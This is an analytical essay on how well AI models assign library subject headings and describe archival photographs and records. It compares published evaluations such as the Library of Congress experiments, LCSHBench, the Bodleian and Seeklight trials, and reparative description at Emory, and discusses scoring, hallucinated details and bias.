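| | Exact match | Concept match |
|---|---|---|
| All three libraries used identical sets of headings | 39.4% | 49.8% |
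| All three had at least one heading in common | 80.7% | 93.3% |
| No two libraries had anything in common | 1.0% | 0.2% |

An exact match requires the whole heading to agree, while a concept match requires only the same main term, which is the part before the first dash. "World War, 1939-1945—Women—Great Britain" and "World War, 1939-1945—Great Britain" are a concept match but not an exact one.

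Tang's view that cataloguers largely agree about a book's topic seems right for the central topic. But ignoring subdivisions raises the share of works with identical sets of headings by only about ten percentage points, so the libraries must also differ over which lesser topics to give headings.

Copied records could make the libraries seem to agree more than they do. To check this, Tang looked separately at 67,624 works whose records came from three different cataloguing agencies. All three records shared a main term for 76.9% of these works, compared with 81.4% without the restriction. The paper doesn't explain why that 81.4% is lower than the 93.3% in its main results, so the drop of 4.5 percentage points is more useful than either figure. The drop suggests that copying accounts for only a small part of the agreement. However, a cataloguer may have looked at an old record before writing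 a new one, and agency codes wouldn't show this.

### Precision, recall and F1

When past records serve as the answer key, precision is the share of the suggested headings that are right, and recall is the share of the right headings that the software suggested. F1 combines the two:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. If software suggests 100 headings for a book, including all four correct ones, its recall is 100% and its precision is 4%. The ordinary average of the two is 52%, but F1 is about 8%.

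Suppose that Harvard and Princeton each give *The Long Furrow*, the invented history book about the Women's Land Army, three headings, two of which are the same. If Harvard's record is the answer key, Princeton's has a precision and a recall of two-thirds, and so an F1 of 0.67, even though Princeton's cataloguer may have done nothing wrong. Harvard would get the same score if Princeton's record were the key.

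Real libraries score about this well against each other. For half of the works in Tang's comparison, at least 50% of the distinct headings the libraries used appeared in all three records, so any two of the libraries would score at least 0.67 against each other on those works by exact match. The equivalent figure for concept match is about 0.92. Software with an exact-match score of 0.67 might therefore be as good as a competent cataloguer, but software with a score of 0.2 would need to improve a lot.

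The choice of matching rule can also change a score a lot. For the book about the Salween Peace Park, for example, Daniels's nine headings used five different main terms, and the AI tool's six headings used six. None of the tool's headings exactly matched any of Daniels's. In the closest pair, one heading had "Indigenous people" and "Myanmar" where the other had "Indigenous peoples" and "Burma".

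If the scorer forgives the singular "people", one of the tool's six main terms is right, for a precision of 0.17. It matches one of Daniels's five, for a recall of 0.20. F1 is then about 0.18. Other rules give other scores for the same list:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0/6 | 0/9 | 0 |
| Exact match, forgiving "people" and "Myanmar" | 1/6 | 1/9 | 0.13 |
| Concept match, forgiving "people" | 1/6 | 1/5 | 0.18 |
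| Concept match, also accepting "Nature conservation" for "Conservation of natural resources" | 2/6 | 2/5 | 0.36 |

A second cataloguer could change the score too. Suppose another library had used the park itself as a heading, which Daniels considered and rejected, and the answer key combined both libraries' choices. Two of the tool's six main terms would then be among the six in the key, and its F1 would rise from 0.18 to 0.33 under the same rule.

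### The Library of Congress experiment, 2022 to 2024

According to its project report, *Exploring Computational Description*, the Library of Congress acquires hundreds of e-books a day and has a large backlog. In 2022 it began an experiment to find out whether machine learning could produce good records in bulk, which methods were most promising, and how they might help cataloguers. Schumann, Kühler and Mergel (2026) report in *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* that the initial budget was $250,000, which came from a trust fund rather than from Congress. A contractor, Digirati, built and tested the software.

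In the first phase, from 2022 to 2023, Digirati tested five systems on about 23,000 e-books, mostly in English, that already had catalogue records. Four mainly picked out the title, the author's name and similar details from the text. The fifth, the Finnish toolbox Annif, suggested subjects from the first 5,000 words of each book. ChatGPT came out after the project had chosen its five systems, so GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 got only a limited trial on titles and authors.

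The Library of Congress's *Exploring Computational Description Final Presentation* predicted scores of no more than about 30% for Library of Congress Subject Headings, compared with 80% or more for most other fields. The 23,000 books had about 26,000 different headings, and only about 1,800 of those appeared three or more times, so software that learns from examples would have had only one or two books from which to learn most headings. The presentation also cited research in which expert cataloguers agreed exactly only 30 to 50% of the time.

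The second phase, from 2023 to 2024, used LLMs to produce complete MARC records. The Library of Congress's *Toward Piloting Computational Description Final Presentation* describes fine-tuning models from the French company Mistral on 1,570 records and testing them on 400 others. The fine-tuned models did better on every field than models given only instructions.

The published results vary considerably. The table includes figures from the library's project page, also called *Exploring Computational Description*, and from *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, a talk by the project's leaders, Saccucci and Potter (2025).

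| Phase | Account | Titles and authors | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library of Congress report | Over 95% accuracy | Genre only: under 30% |
| 1 | Library of Congress interview | Below 95% F1 | 35% (Annif) |
| 1 | Schumann and colleagues | 80–90% for fields such as title | Lower |
| 2 | Library of Congress interview | Up to 90% F1 on some fields | 26% F1 |
| 2 | Schumann and colleagues | About 80% for most fields | About 50% |
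| 1 and 2 | Library of Congress project page | About 85% | At or below 50% |
| Several models, including GPTs and Mistral | Saccucci and Potter | Up to 99% | Below 50% |

The interview doesn't specify which phase its figures come from, but Annif was part of the first phase, and the LLM work described in the interview matches the second.

The first-phase results for titles and authors are hard to reconcile. The library had set a target of 95% F1, but Caroline Saccucci said in the Library of Congress interview that the models reached it only for the library's own control numbers. The report's "over 95%" measures accuracy, not F1, and the figures may also describe different models or different parts of the title. The figures in the first-phase presentation's summary were lower, at 65 to 80% for titles, names and publication details. "Up to 99%" is a best result, so it shouldn't be compared with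 an average.

The two figures for subjects in the second phase, 26% and about 50%, also differ widely. The lower figure is how often LLMs predicted the LCSH terms that cataloguers had assigned. The higher one may include partial matches. No account gives a figure above 50% for subjects, so the gap between copying a title and choosing a subject is much clearer than the exact score for either.

A target of 95% makes sense for titles, because two people copying the same title page should nearly always agree. Expert cataloguers would also miss it for subjects. In Tang's data, a library used 86.9% of the headings on which the other two agreed, or 93.0% when matched by main term. The software's subject scores were far below these figures, so it met neither the human standard nor the library's target.

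Some of its mistakes concerned form more than topic. When cataloguers marked second-phase subjects as wrong, the reason was often that the subdivisions were in the wrong order, a heading lacked a place, or it was in the wrong MARC field. A program could correct the order of the subdivisions by applying the rules, but it would need a better analysis of the book to detect that a heading named only one of the countries the book covered.

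The second-phase scores may also overstate the software's ability. Many books have library cataloguing data printed near the front, and the Library of Congress team listed as an open question how far the LLMs had relied on it. The team also wondered how much information about the books the models already had. Finding a heading printed in the book is useful to the library, but it doesn't show that an LLM can do subject analysis.

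### What a general-purpose LLM scored in 2026

All of those results come from models from 2024 or earlier. To make newer systems easier to compare, Tang turned part of the three libraries' catalogues into a public test, LCSHBench. It has 22,346 books in 15 languages, with fewer than a quarter in English. At least two agencies independently gave each book LCSH headings, and under the standard answer key, any heading that any of the libraries used counts as correct.

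As a baseline, Tang gave the LLM deepseek-chat the catalogue details of 2,002 of the books, such as title, author and any summary or table of contents, and asked it for subject headings. The model's F1 score was 0.161 by exact match and 0.384 by concept match.

Even a library whose headings were all in the answer key would score only about 0.8, so that is a fairer comparison for the LLM than a perfect 1. The key has about four headings per book because it combines several libraries' choices, while each library in the larger study used fewer than three on average. The 0.8 is rough because the two sets of books differ, but the LLM's score is still far below it.

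The exact score is so low partly because cataloguers often assemble LCSH headings themselves, by adding subdivisions to a main term. Nearly 79% of the headings in the test have at least one subdivision. Only 41% of the correct headings were in the vocabulary of about 515,000 terms that Tang used, although 85% of the main terms were. An LLM that identifies the topic but puts the subdivisions in the wrong order gets no credit.

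That can't explain the concept score of 0.384, which ignores subdivisions. The LLM must have lost marks there by missing topics, adding topics that no library used, or not using the approved name for a topic.

The LLM's scores fell to 0.118 by exact match and 0.318 by concept match when it chose from a shortlist of existing headings. Many of the right headings would not have been on the shortlist, because nobody had stored them ready-made.

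Tang also tested programs that produce such shortlists, and which one did best depended on the measure. Counting exact matches, a small model that can run on a laptop and cost less than a dollar to train found 65.9% of the available correct headings within its top 200 suggestions. A much larger commercial model from OpenAI found 62.3%. Counting concept matches, OpenAI's model did better, with 76.2% to the small model's 73.2%. The small model was much better with Korean books and slightly worse with English ones, so a library with mostly English books could easily buy the wrong system if it looked only at the overall exact-match score.

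Much higher figures usually come from easier tasks. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (September 2026) reported a score of 0.889 for sorting texts by subject, but the task used only 21 broad classes and texts written by AI models. With 133 genres and forms, the best score was 0.261. Knowing which of the 21 classes *The Long Furrow* belongs to would not tell a reader that it is about women. Bommarito warns that the scores don't estimate accuracy on real catalogue data.

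### Why librarians preferred the system that came fourth

D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, *SemEval-2025 Task 5*, to suggest subjects for English and German records from TIB, the technical library in Hanover. The organisers calculated precision, recall and F1, and also had subject specialists judge the suggestions. The German National Library's entry, which combined the votes of several LLMs, came fourth by F1 and first in the specialists' judgement.

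This is probably because F1 treats every suggestion outside the answer key as equally wrong. Suppose the existing record for *The Long Furrow* has two headings, women in the war and women farm workers. System A suggests both, along with ploughing, tractors and the history of furniture. System B suggests women in the war, along with prisoners of war, wartime food supply, rural life and women's employment, all of which the book discusses. System A has an F1 of 0.57 and System B has 0.29. Many librarians would still prefer System B, because three of System A's five suggestions would mislead readers.

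The German library's benchmark of July 2026 found something similar with the same LLM method. Kähler and colleagues tested ten methods on 4,651 German scholarly books, spread evenly over 20 subject areas. The vocabulary had 204,056 terms from the library's own list. Each system suggested subjects from the title alone, and most also did so from the first 30,000 characters of the text. Subject librarians then rated the top five suggestions of six of the methods on a scale from 0 for "false" to 3 for "very useful". They judged whether a reader could sensibly find the book by searching for the term, not whether the term followed the cataloguing rules. The librarians' scores below are a version of F1 that gives partial credit:

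| Method | F1, titles | F1, opening text | Librarians, titles | Librarians, opening text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-Transformer, a trained classifier | 0.467 | 0.398 | 0.530 | 0.512 |
| Omikuji, a trained classifier | 0.417 | 0.343 | 0.499 | 0.525 |
| LLM ensemble | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.576 | 0.601 |

The LLM ensemble got the best ratings, mainly because many more of its suggestions were "useful" or "slightly useful" and fewer were false. It produced only slightly more "very useful" terms than the other methods.

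The LLM ensemble also did relatively well on rare subjects. When Kähler and colleagues gave these more weight, the ensemble overtook XR-Transformer on the opening text, with an F1 of 0.362 against 0.339. An LLM's general training may cover a topic that few past records mention. Rare terms matter to readers because a search for a common one may return thousands of books.

The classifiers agreed with past records more often when they had only a title. This may be partly because a title usually contains fewer distractions than 30,000 characters of text, but the classifiers also had more titles to learn from, about 951,000 compared with about 167,000 texts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that software should ignore the text, and the librarians rated the LLM ensemble slightly higher when it had the text.

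Expert ratings also have weaknesses. A librarian may accept a plausible term that they would not have thought of themselves. The librarians rated each method on a different sample of 500 to 600 books so that no one saw the same book twice. Small differences between methods may therefore be due to the samples. The librarians also rated only the software's suggestions. If they had rated cataloguers' headings on the same scale, without knowing which were which, the results would show how close the software came to cataloguers and whether it ever did better.

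F1 against past records is a reasonable measure for a library that wants its records to follow the rules, although it also penalises legitimate alternative headings. The ratings better reflect what readers need, so they are more relevant if the library wants readers to find books that would otherwise have no headings.

The LLM ensemble took about one second per title on two powerful graphics processors, roughly a hundred times as long as XR-Transformer. The library's current system handles 170,000 publications a year, and the ensemble could process their titles in only about two days. But longer texts take much more time, and Kähler and colleagues judged the ensemble too slow for large volumes in daily use.

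### Inventions in the Bodleian's records

The Bodleian Libraries in Oxford tested whether AI models could produce an entire catalogue record from page images. The test, reported in *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* in July 2026, used 87 early European dissertations, mostly from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The library had only just scanned them, so the models were unlikely to have seen the texts in training. The team tried each of five models with 12 versions of the instructions, which produced 5,220 records.

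The scores are a poor measure of subject heading accuracy because the team compared whole records with the text of the old catalogue cards, which mainly gave the title, author, date, language and place. GPT-4.1-mini's MARC records had an average word overlap of 0.332 with the cards, where 1 would mean exactly the same words. GPT-5, a larger and newer model, scored 0.315. Neither figure is an error rate, because a record could lose marks for correct extra information. For 13 dissertations, the team also had fuller modern records, and no model's overlap with those exceeded 0.144.

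In the first record the team processed, for a dissertation from 1759, GPT-4.1 gave the right date in two output formats and 1770 in a third. It gave the volume's height as 22 cm, although the images included no scale. It also added links to the Library of Congress's lists of approved subjects and names. The subject "International law" was plausible, but its link pointed to a nonexistent entry, and the link for Leiden University led to a person's entry.

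*Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* reports that such mistakes appeared inconsistently across records. Someone who always writes "Myanmar" instead of "Burma" can correct every record at once after learning the approved form. Invented links that appear in only some records are harder to remove in bulk, although a program could check whether each link works.

The LCSH Recommendation Tool, which Daniels tried, already does this kind of check. According to *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool*, it marks real headings green and invented ones red, then gives the list an overall score. A high score would not mean that the headings suit the book.

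### Repeated tests and the cataloguing rules

Models change quickly, but few researchers repeat a cataloguing test on newer versions. *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?*, Han's paper for the 2026 Dublin Core metadata conference, reports a test repeated after eight months. In both rounds, ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini each created records for the same seven items from scanned pages, using the same four versions of the instructions. All four models had changed between the rounds.

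The records became more accurate and complete, especially in details copied from the page. The models had also largely stopped inventing missing information and wrote "Not Available" instead. But all four still had trouble assigning approved subject terms, and their links to author records were unreliable. Han reports no numerical scores, and seven items are too few to show how large the improvement was. Still, much older models at the Library of Congress had also copied details better than they assigned subjects.

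More detailed instructions helped in the first round but had no consistent advantage in the second. The Bodleian team also got slightly better average results from its simpler instructions. A library that has spent months refining its prompts may need to revise them when the model changes.

Better access to the rules might help with subjects. Chan, who found that live vocabulary searches alone were not enough for Claude, has designed a comparison of six versions of the system:

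- Claude relying only on its training
- Claude with live searches of the vocabulary
- Claude with the searches and the cataloguing manual, prepared for retrieval in four different ways

Experts will help establish the right answers in advance, and Claude will have to cite the rule behind each decision. The paper reports no scores yet, but the results should show how much of the problem came from missing rules. If the version with the manual still chooses the wrong topics, the cause must be something else, perhaps the subject analysis or how little of the book the model received.

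### The models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest models of late 2026 on subject headings. The German ensemble used open models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which were already old by July. The Bodleian's newest model was GPT-5, and LCSHBench's LLM score comes from one general-purpose model that did not have the books' full text. The published scores therefore understate what is now possible by an unknown amount.

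The improvement could be large, because a current model can read a whole book, look up each term and consult the rules before it answers, while the LCSHBench baseline had to produce headings from a short description. But the Bodleian's results suggest that a newer model won't necessarily do better at every cataloguing task. Exact scores will also stay below 1, however good the models become, as long as cataloguers choose different headings.

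Stronger models are also harder to test. Tang points out that the right headings for published books are already in public catalogues, which may be in the models' training data. A model could score well by reproducing Harvard's record for a book, and then do much worse on a new book that no library has catalogued. The most useful test would therefore use books published after the model's training ended, and compare its headings with those of at least two cataloguers working independently.

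## Archives, photographs and contested terms: when the context lies outside the item

Even a new, uncatalogued book has a title, a contents page and an introduction, because its author wrote it for strangers. People write letters to someone who already knows the family, and keep photographs for relatives who can name every face. A case file makes sense to the office that opened it, but the reason for opening it may be in a different file. Proctor (2025), in *Augmenting the Archivist*, imagines a print marked "Dad's 50th Birthday" in an archive where nobody knows which of the ten people round the cake is Dad, or whose dad he is.

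Software that gets better at processing pages and pictures will not necessarily get better at finding context that lies outside them. The missing fact may be in another box or in a donor's memory, or it may not exist anywhere.

### Three men on a bench

The library at American University in Washington, D.C., tested Seeklight, an AI tool from the digital library JSTOR, on a 1960s photograph. Seeklight titled it "Three men eating watermelon on a bench". Staff changed the title to "Leon, John, and Martin Hupka eating watermelons on a bench" and recorded that all three were volunteers in the Peace Corps, a US government programme that sends people to work abroad. The donor had supplied the names, according to Davis, Mundt and Nellis (2026), who ran or oversaw the trial.

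The photograph shows the men, the bench and the fruit, and a careful viewer might guess the decade from the clothes. The men's names and their reason for being there have to come from another source. Seeklight's title is accurate, and a cataloguer without the donor's list would probably have written a similar one. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether people have better judgement than software, because the people had more information.

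General information about a collection can also mislead. Staff had given Seeklight a single sentence about all 444 images, saying that Hupka took them in Colombia while working in community development. "Community development" then appeared among the subject headings for the watermelon picture. The sentence also implies that Hupka took that picture, but he is sitting on the bench in it, so someone else probably took it.

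Adding names can change what a photograph is about. Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, had a picture captioned "Spelman Commencement 1981". Proctor's fuller caption identifies a new graduate, Tanya Trippett, with her mother, who graduated in 1952, and her grandmother, who graduated in 1925. A historian of Black women's education might want that picture but would have no reason to open it under the old caption.

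About 80% of the 1,253 photographs in the Spelman collection had no names attached, and only 15% of those mainly showed buildings or grounds. The college has also digitised yearbooks, student newspapers and playbills, so some of the missing names may be in the same archive.

### Posters, folders and letters

The American University library also tried Seeklight on protest posters from the 1960s and 1970s. Staff reviewed 180 of them and counted how many of the tool's entries they could use unchanged:

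| Field | Usable unchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 174 | 97% |
| Description | 152 | 84% |
| Creator | 73 | 41% |
| Subject headings | 20 | 11% |
| Names of people and organisations | 5 | 3% |

Seeklight didn't check names against the Library of Congress's approved list, so staff had to do that. The last figure therefore doesn't mean that Seeklight named the wrong people on 97% of the posters. Many of the subject headings were also usable but broke LCSH rules.

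One poster had a cartoon of three men plotting over a map. Seeklight's description gave the slogan, the organiser, the date of the march and the artist's signature. Staff added that the men were Hubert Humphrey, Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon, who was dressed as Napoleon. This context was outside the poster but not obscure, and a stronger model might well recognise the caricatures.

The results were worse for 356 folders of papers from a Washington property firm. JSTOR had advised against using Seeklight on whole folders, because it samples their contents instead of processing everything. The description of one 111-page folder mostly repeated the background information staff had entered. It mentioned appraisals, leases and letters about properties in Washington, but didn't identify the properties. Davis and colleagues say such descriptions looked plausible at first glance, which makes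 them more troublesome than obvious nonsense.

Seeklight's results with letters were more promising. In a preliminary review, it transcribed 119 letters from a Peace Corps volunteer in India very well, including the handwriting. In the invented example of Peg's wartime letters, a historian could search a full transcript for the Italian prisoners even if the archivist's description left them out, but could not learn from it that an aunt had burned some of the letters.

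Davis and colleagues report that the library now produces descriptions at about three times its previous rate. They also found that Seeklight's work on a set of photographs without individual captions was comparable to what a cataloguer without inside knowledge could have done. The library helps JSTOR develop the tool, so an independent test would be useful, but these are real gains for material that might otherwise have waited years to be described.

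### Invented facts

In *‘Appears to be about’*, Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 4o, a general-purpose chatbot, on 140 items from the archive of 4-H, the largest youth development organisation in the United States. They used the free version and informal instructions, because a small community archive would probably do the same. ChatGPT produced records in Dublin Core, a simple format with 15 basic fields. The records had 14 fields on average, and the researchers judged about 70% of the fields accurate, so a typical record had about four inaccurate fields.

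Some of the errors were inventions. ChatGPT placed items in larger collections that sounded plausible but didn't exist. A scan of a video cassette showed a production company's name, "The Production Center at Arthur Young", and ChatGPT described the cassette as a brochure by a person called Arthur Young. In the most worrying case, it made up a document's transcription, including headings and contact details, and then based a catalogue record on it. The record matched the transcription, so a reviewer who compared only those two would have found nothing wrong.

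ChatGPT could also mark a field as unknown, and on average 81% of those markings were correct. But it marked only about 1.5 fields per record, and records with no such markings were no more accurate than the rest, so an archivist could not take their absence as a sign of accuracy. The repeated test on books suggests that this may be improving, since newer models had largely stopped inventing missing details.

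*ArchiveGPT* (Abele, Anders and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and expert descriptions of 40 cards from a German archaeological archive. Each card had at least one photograph and a typed or handwritten label. Experts and an open model, InternVL2, filled in the same ten-field template, and 139 people rated the results. The raters judged the experts' descriptions more accurate and more useful. They correctly identified whether a description came from AI 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

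A non-expert had chosen the best of the model's three attempts at each card, which should have raised its ratings. The raters saw the photographs without the labels, and only 29 of them were experts in archives or archaeology, so their ratings measure how accurate a description seemed. A description with the wrong excavation site could have scored well. *Institutional Books* (2026), which reports on captioning pictures from digitised books, suggests, as a hypothesis rather than a finding, that false but plausible descriptions are especially likely for ambiguous historical images.

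Software doesn't always make the same kinds of errors with archives as with books, where it copied details well but chose subjects badly. Hribar tested five AI services on archival records in *Applicability of General-Purpose Language Models for Archival Description* and found them unreliable at counting pages and spotting graphics, but more useful for summarising contents. An ordinary program can count the pages in a file, so an archive shouldn't need an LLM for that.

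### Missing provenance

Most of the 4-H records did not include where the item came from. ChatGPT also sometimes mistook the date a document was scanned for the date it was written. But Wise and colleagues had uploaded items individually without explaining what the collection was, and they say they would supply that information next time. The test shows how ChatGPT performs without that context, which busy volunteers may well leave out.

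Archives can lose context even when no AI is involved. The university library in Frankfurt has photographs that the German Colonial Society and its successors collected between 1887 and 1943. Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues (2026) examined the collection's 62,519 records in *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval*. Only 34% name a photographer and 23% give a date, and many titles are just a shelf number. One photograph survives as a print and two lantern slides. The print's caption names the village and the activity shown, but the slides have only a lecture series' general label, so anyone who finds a slide first will not learn the village's name from it.

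Software is good at repairing this kind of damage. It can compare images to link the slides to the print, and so to the village. Gavali and colleagues also used visual similarity to connect three photographs of the same car outside different buildings, although only one record mentioned its licence plate. A person would have had to remember that car among tens of thousands of pictures. An image-captioning model also included the name "Hotel Rümmler" from a sign, which was missing from the record.

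These successes depend on a clue surviving somewhere. One Frankfurt photograph shows an indistinct plant, known to be a sisal agave only because an expert once said so.

### Labels for people

In the Frankfurt collection, 22.0% of records that classify people as European name someone, compared with 3.5% of those that classify people as African. Even that 3.5% includes descriptions such as "2 plantation workers". Most of the people named in the collection are colonial officials and politicians.

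No model can recover a name that nobody wrote down, but software could worsen the imbalance in who can be found. Programs that link names to reference databases tend to favour famous people, and colonised people are often missing from those databases. A reader could find a governor under every spelling of his name but not the people standing next to him in a photograph.

Old terms can spread in a similar way. The Frankfurt project needs a model that learns keywords from records people have already tagged. One of those records has the tags "man", "spear", "weapons" and "population". A model trained on many such records would probably tag similar pictures the same way, and the usual test, which compares its tags with past records, would count them as correct. An archive that wants to change its language therefore needs a different measure of success.

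Gavali and colleagues identify these risks but do not measure how often they occur in the collection. Experts will review and correct the project's output. People also created the original imbalance, and *Automating intellectual freedom* acknowledges that human cataloguers bring their own biases, but it warns that AI could spread bias on a scale not seen before.

### Claude and the Langmuir photographs

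Reparative description means revising catalogue records to remove or explain harmful or outdated language. It takes a lot of work. The library at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran a two-year project to audit and revise its guides to archival collections. Luke and Stratton (2025), in *Inclusive Metadata in Digital Libraries*, interviewed staff at eight US research universities and found that only one of the universities had audited its digital library records with inclusion in mind. Most lacked the time, staff or money for a large audit. If people stay in charge of revisions, the old wording may therefore remain in the records for years.

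Emory University in Atlanta faced this problem with the Robert Langmuir collection, more than 12,000 photographs of African American life from the late 1880s to the 1970s. A dealer had assembled it, so for most of the images the only evidence of provenance is what they show. Much of the bias lay in mismatches between pictures and their descriptions, which a search for offensive words would have missed.

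In a 2025 presentation, *Metadata Remediation through Human-AI Collaboration*, Roke reported on an attempt to improve the records with Claude. The researchers showed students and staff at the library three versions of a description: the existing human one, one by Claude, and a hybrid. Of 118 participants, 96 preferred the Claude or hybrid versions.

For example, the original title of one photograph copied the caption, "A Satin-Glo girl, Blanch Thompson, manager of the brown skin models". The machine version called Thompson a "Theatrical Performer and Manager" and described the headdress, beaded top and fringed skirt. The hybrid also explained that the Brown Skin Models were a performance troupe. A reader who had never heard of the troupe would learn much more from the hybrid, and would be less likely to mistake "brown skin models" for the cataloguer's own words.

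But the original description also included "Woodward Studio Chgo.", and neither new description mentions the studio. The studio may be named elsewhere in the record, but a historian tracing its work would not find it in these descriptions. The machine-generated title on Roke's slide also misspells Thompson's first name. Someone recruited at a library entrance can judge whether a description is clear and detailed, but is unlikely to know whether all the details are true.

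The existing descriptions were also thin. Emory estimated that researching and describing an image properly takes about ten minutes, and nobody compared Claude with an archivist who had taken that long. The study shows that Claude improved on what the library had, which is the right comparison if the library would otherwise leave the records unchanged.

The researchers then built a trial system and checked its output against a standard set of criteria:

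| Criterion | Met |
|---|---|
| Plain, accessible language | 98% |
| Consistency | 94% |
| Up-to-date terms | 92% |
| Completeness | 81% |
| Fit with users' expectations | 79% |
| Accuracy | 68% |

Claude was much better at using current language than at getting the facts right. Training on old text evidently doesn't make a model repeat old terms when people instruct it to look out for them. A classifier that learns only from an archive's own records is at greater risk of repeating them.

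Most of the inaccuracies were transcription errors, and outright hallucinations were rare. Claude also inferred personal relationships that the pictures did not clearly show. A description that called two friends a married couple could badly mislead a family historian. Claude accurately flagged highly biased descriptions but was less accurate with milder ones, and it tended to overstate the amount of bias.

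Generating a record for a two-sided image cost about $0.05, compared with about $10 for a person to write one. For 12,000 images, that is $600 instead of $120,000, not including the cost of checking the results. If checking took two minutes per image, staff time would fall from 2,000 hours to 400. Two minutes might be enough to correct a name in a caption, but not to find out whether two people described as married really were.

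An expanded study tested three more LLMs. Osti's *Collaborating for Change?*, written with Roke, appeared in December 2024, before Roke's presentation. The prompts, published as *Initial Assessment*, began with questions about reparative description and then assigned the model the role of a digital curator at Emory. According to Wise and colleagues, the models could identify gaps, harmful language and hidden context in the records without access to the original items. This is useful for a first pass over a large catalogue. However, a model that isn't given the photograph can't reliably detect when the description doesn't match it, and finding such mismatches was one of Emory's main reasons for trying AI.

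### What counts as bias

*Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Bach and colleagues, 2025) examines gender bias in the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue. One description says that Dr Susan Binnie Anderson, a young married woman with two small children, found it hard to keep a medical career going. She tried twice to return full-time, "but this just wasn't to be". No single word is offensive, but some readers will see a plain account of her life and others an assumption that motherhood rules out medicine.

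Five people had marked gendered and biased language in 11,888 descriptions. The researchers used their combined labels to train classifiers to find stereotypes and omissions, where an omission leaves out someone's identity or contribution. The F1 scores were:

| Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|
| The five people, compared with one another | 0.43 |
| The five people, compared with the combined labels | 0.79 |
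| Best classifier, compared with the combined labels | 0.76 |

The classifier's score of 0.76 should be compared with the people's 0.79, since both use the same answer key. The comparison suggests that the classifier did almost as well as the people, although they had helped to write that key. The 0.43 measures agreement among the people, so it isn't comparable with the classifier's score. It matters more, however, because it means that people working from the same definitions often disagreed about what was biased. A more powerful model could predict their answers better without settling who was right.

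Havens and colleagues then discussed the classifiers with ten archivists, curators and other staff who worked with Edinburgh's collections. Participants liked the idea of software picking out descriptions for a person to review, but they did not want it to rewrite the catalogue automatically. One thought the results could support requests for more staff.

A woman may appear in a record only as "Mrs MacDonald", and deleting the gendered title would remove most of what identifies her. One participant used a "Mrs" and the husband's better-documented life to identify the woman in a painting, and learned that her money had helped the couple build an art collection. "Mrs Arthur Hall" is likewise the best clue to Peg's mother's own name.

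The group also argued over a description of a woman's newspaper cuttings that listed housekeeping among her general interests. One participant thought the wording belittled her interests. Another objected that calling it a stereotype might be unfair to her if housekeeping had been her life's mission. More information about the woman could help answer that question.

In another case, someone in the archive's records had called themselves a "Highland traveler". A present-day member of the community asked the archive to replace the term, now considered derogatory, with "Gypsy Roma Traveler". The archivist wondered whether today's community or the person who had chosen the word should decide. The group favoured including and explaining both terms, though they accepted that this makes descriptions clumsy. They also wanted to keep dated versions of each description, so readers could see who had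 used which words and when.

### Who has the standing to decide

An LLM could list and date all the terms a community has used and draft the explanation. It has no authority to choose among them for the community, and an archivist doesn't gain that authority just by being human. Broussard's preference for the right tool doesn't settle who has that authority, because someone must first decide what the tool should do.

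For some Indigenous communities, the question is also whether outsiders should describe or see the material at all. Suppose an archive has a photograph of a ceremony that only certain members of a community may witness. Software that wrote an accurate, searchable description would do more harm than software that wrote a vague one, because it would make the photograph easier for strangers to find. Uploading the photograph to a company's server could itself be a breach, regardless of the description.

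Wise and colleagues chose 4-H's records partly because they did not want to experiment on culturally sensitive material before learning how the AI tools fail. Their wider project aims to make Native and Indigenous collections more accessible to the communities they came from. They plan to continue the work with community representatives, and may refuse AI altogether if its harm to communities and the environment outweighs its benefits.

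Communities that control archival material may still want to share it. People in the countries where the Frankfurt photographs were taken use the collection for research, exhibitions and teaching, and better descriptions could help them find pictures of their own towns. A community with a small archive and no paid staff might reasonably choose AI as the only practical way to open it up. An institution can't infer from the photographs whether a community would want them shared or restricted.

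### Facts that an archive can supply

American University later found a way to give Seeklight the donor's descriptions, matched to the images by file name. The results were more specific and accurate, and staff spent much less time editing them. With the descriptions included, the tool could accept only 15 to 20 images at a time, so Hupka's 444 photographs would need at least 23 batches. JSTOR could presumably remove this limit, which is specific to its product.

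The men on the bench therefore went unnamed because nobody supplied information that the library already had. The imaginary 4-H collections had the same cause, since someone could have told ChatGPT which collection it was working on. Processing every page would probably improve the descriptions of the property folders, and a better model might recognise Nixon. None of these errors is a good reason to think that description will always need a person, although a person still has to find the donor's list and notice when it is wrong.

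There may be no list to supply for many of the Langmuir photographs or for the unnamed people in Frankfurt. In those cases, software should record that the fact is unknown, and someone may need to ask people who might remember. Spelman's former students have been pressing for more detail about the college's photographs, and some could probably supply names that no archivist or model could work out.

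More information also helps with contested terms, but only up to a point. Once a community and an archive have agreed on wording, software could apply it to thousands of records far faster than staff could. If the archive runs the software before then, the wording will come from its old records or from the model's training.

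## Decisions about people: missing facts against consistency

Staff could easily add the missing names to the photograph of the three men on the bench. A missing fact can do far more damage when an office is deciding whether someone owes money, goes to university or goes to jail. Officials could supply the fact, but they may also be inconsistent, so letting them decide may not lead to a better decision.

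### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earned each fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data. Where it had only an annual figure, it divided that figure evenly across 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

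Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and rightly draws benefits for the other half:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and A$1,000 of income would have reduced it to A$100 (both rates are invented), the department would demand A$400 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, from someone who owed nothing.

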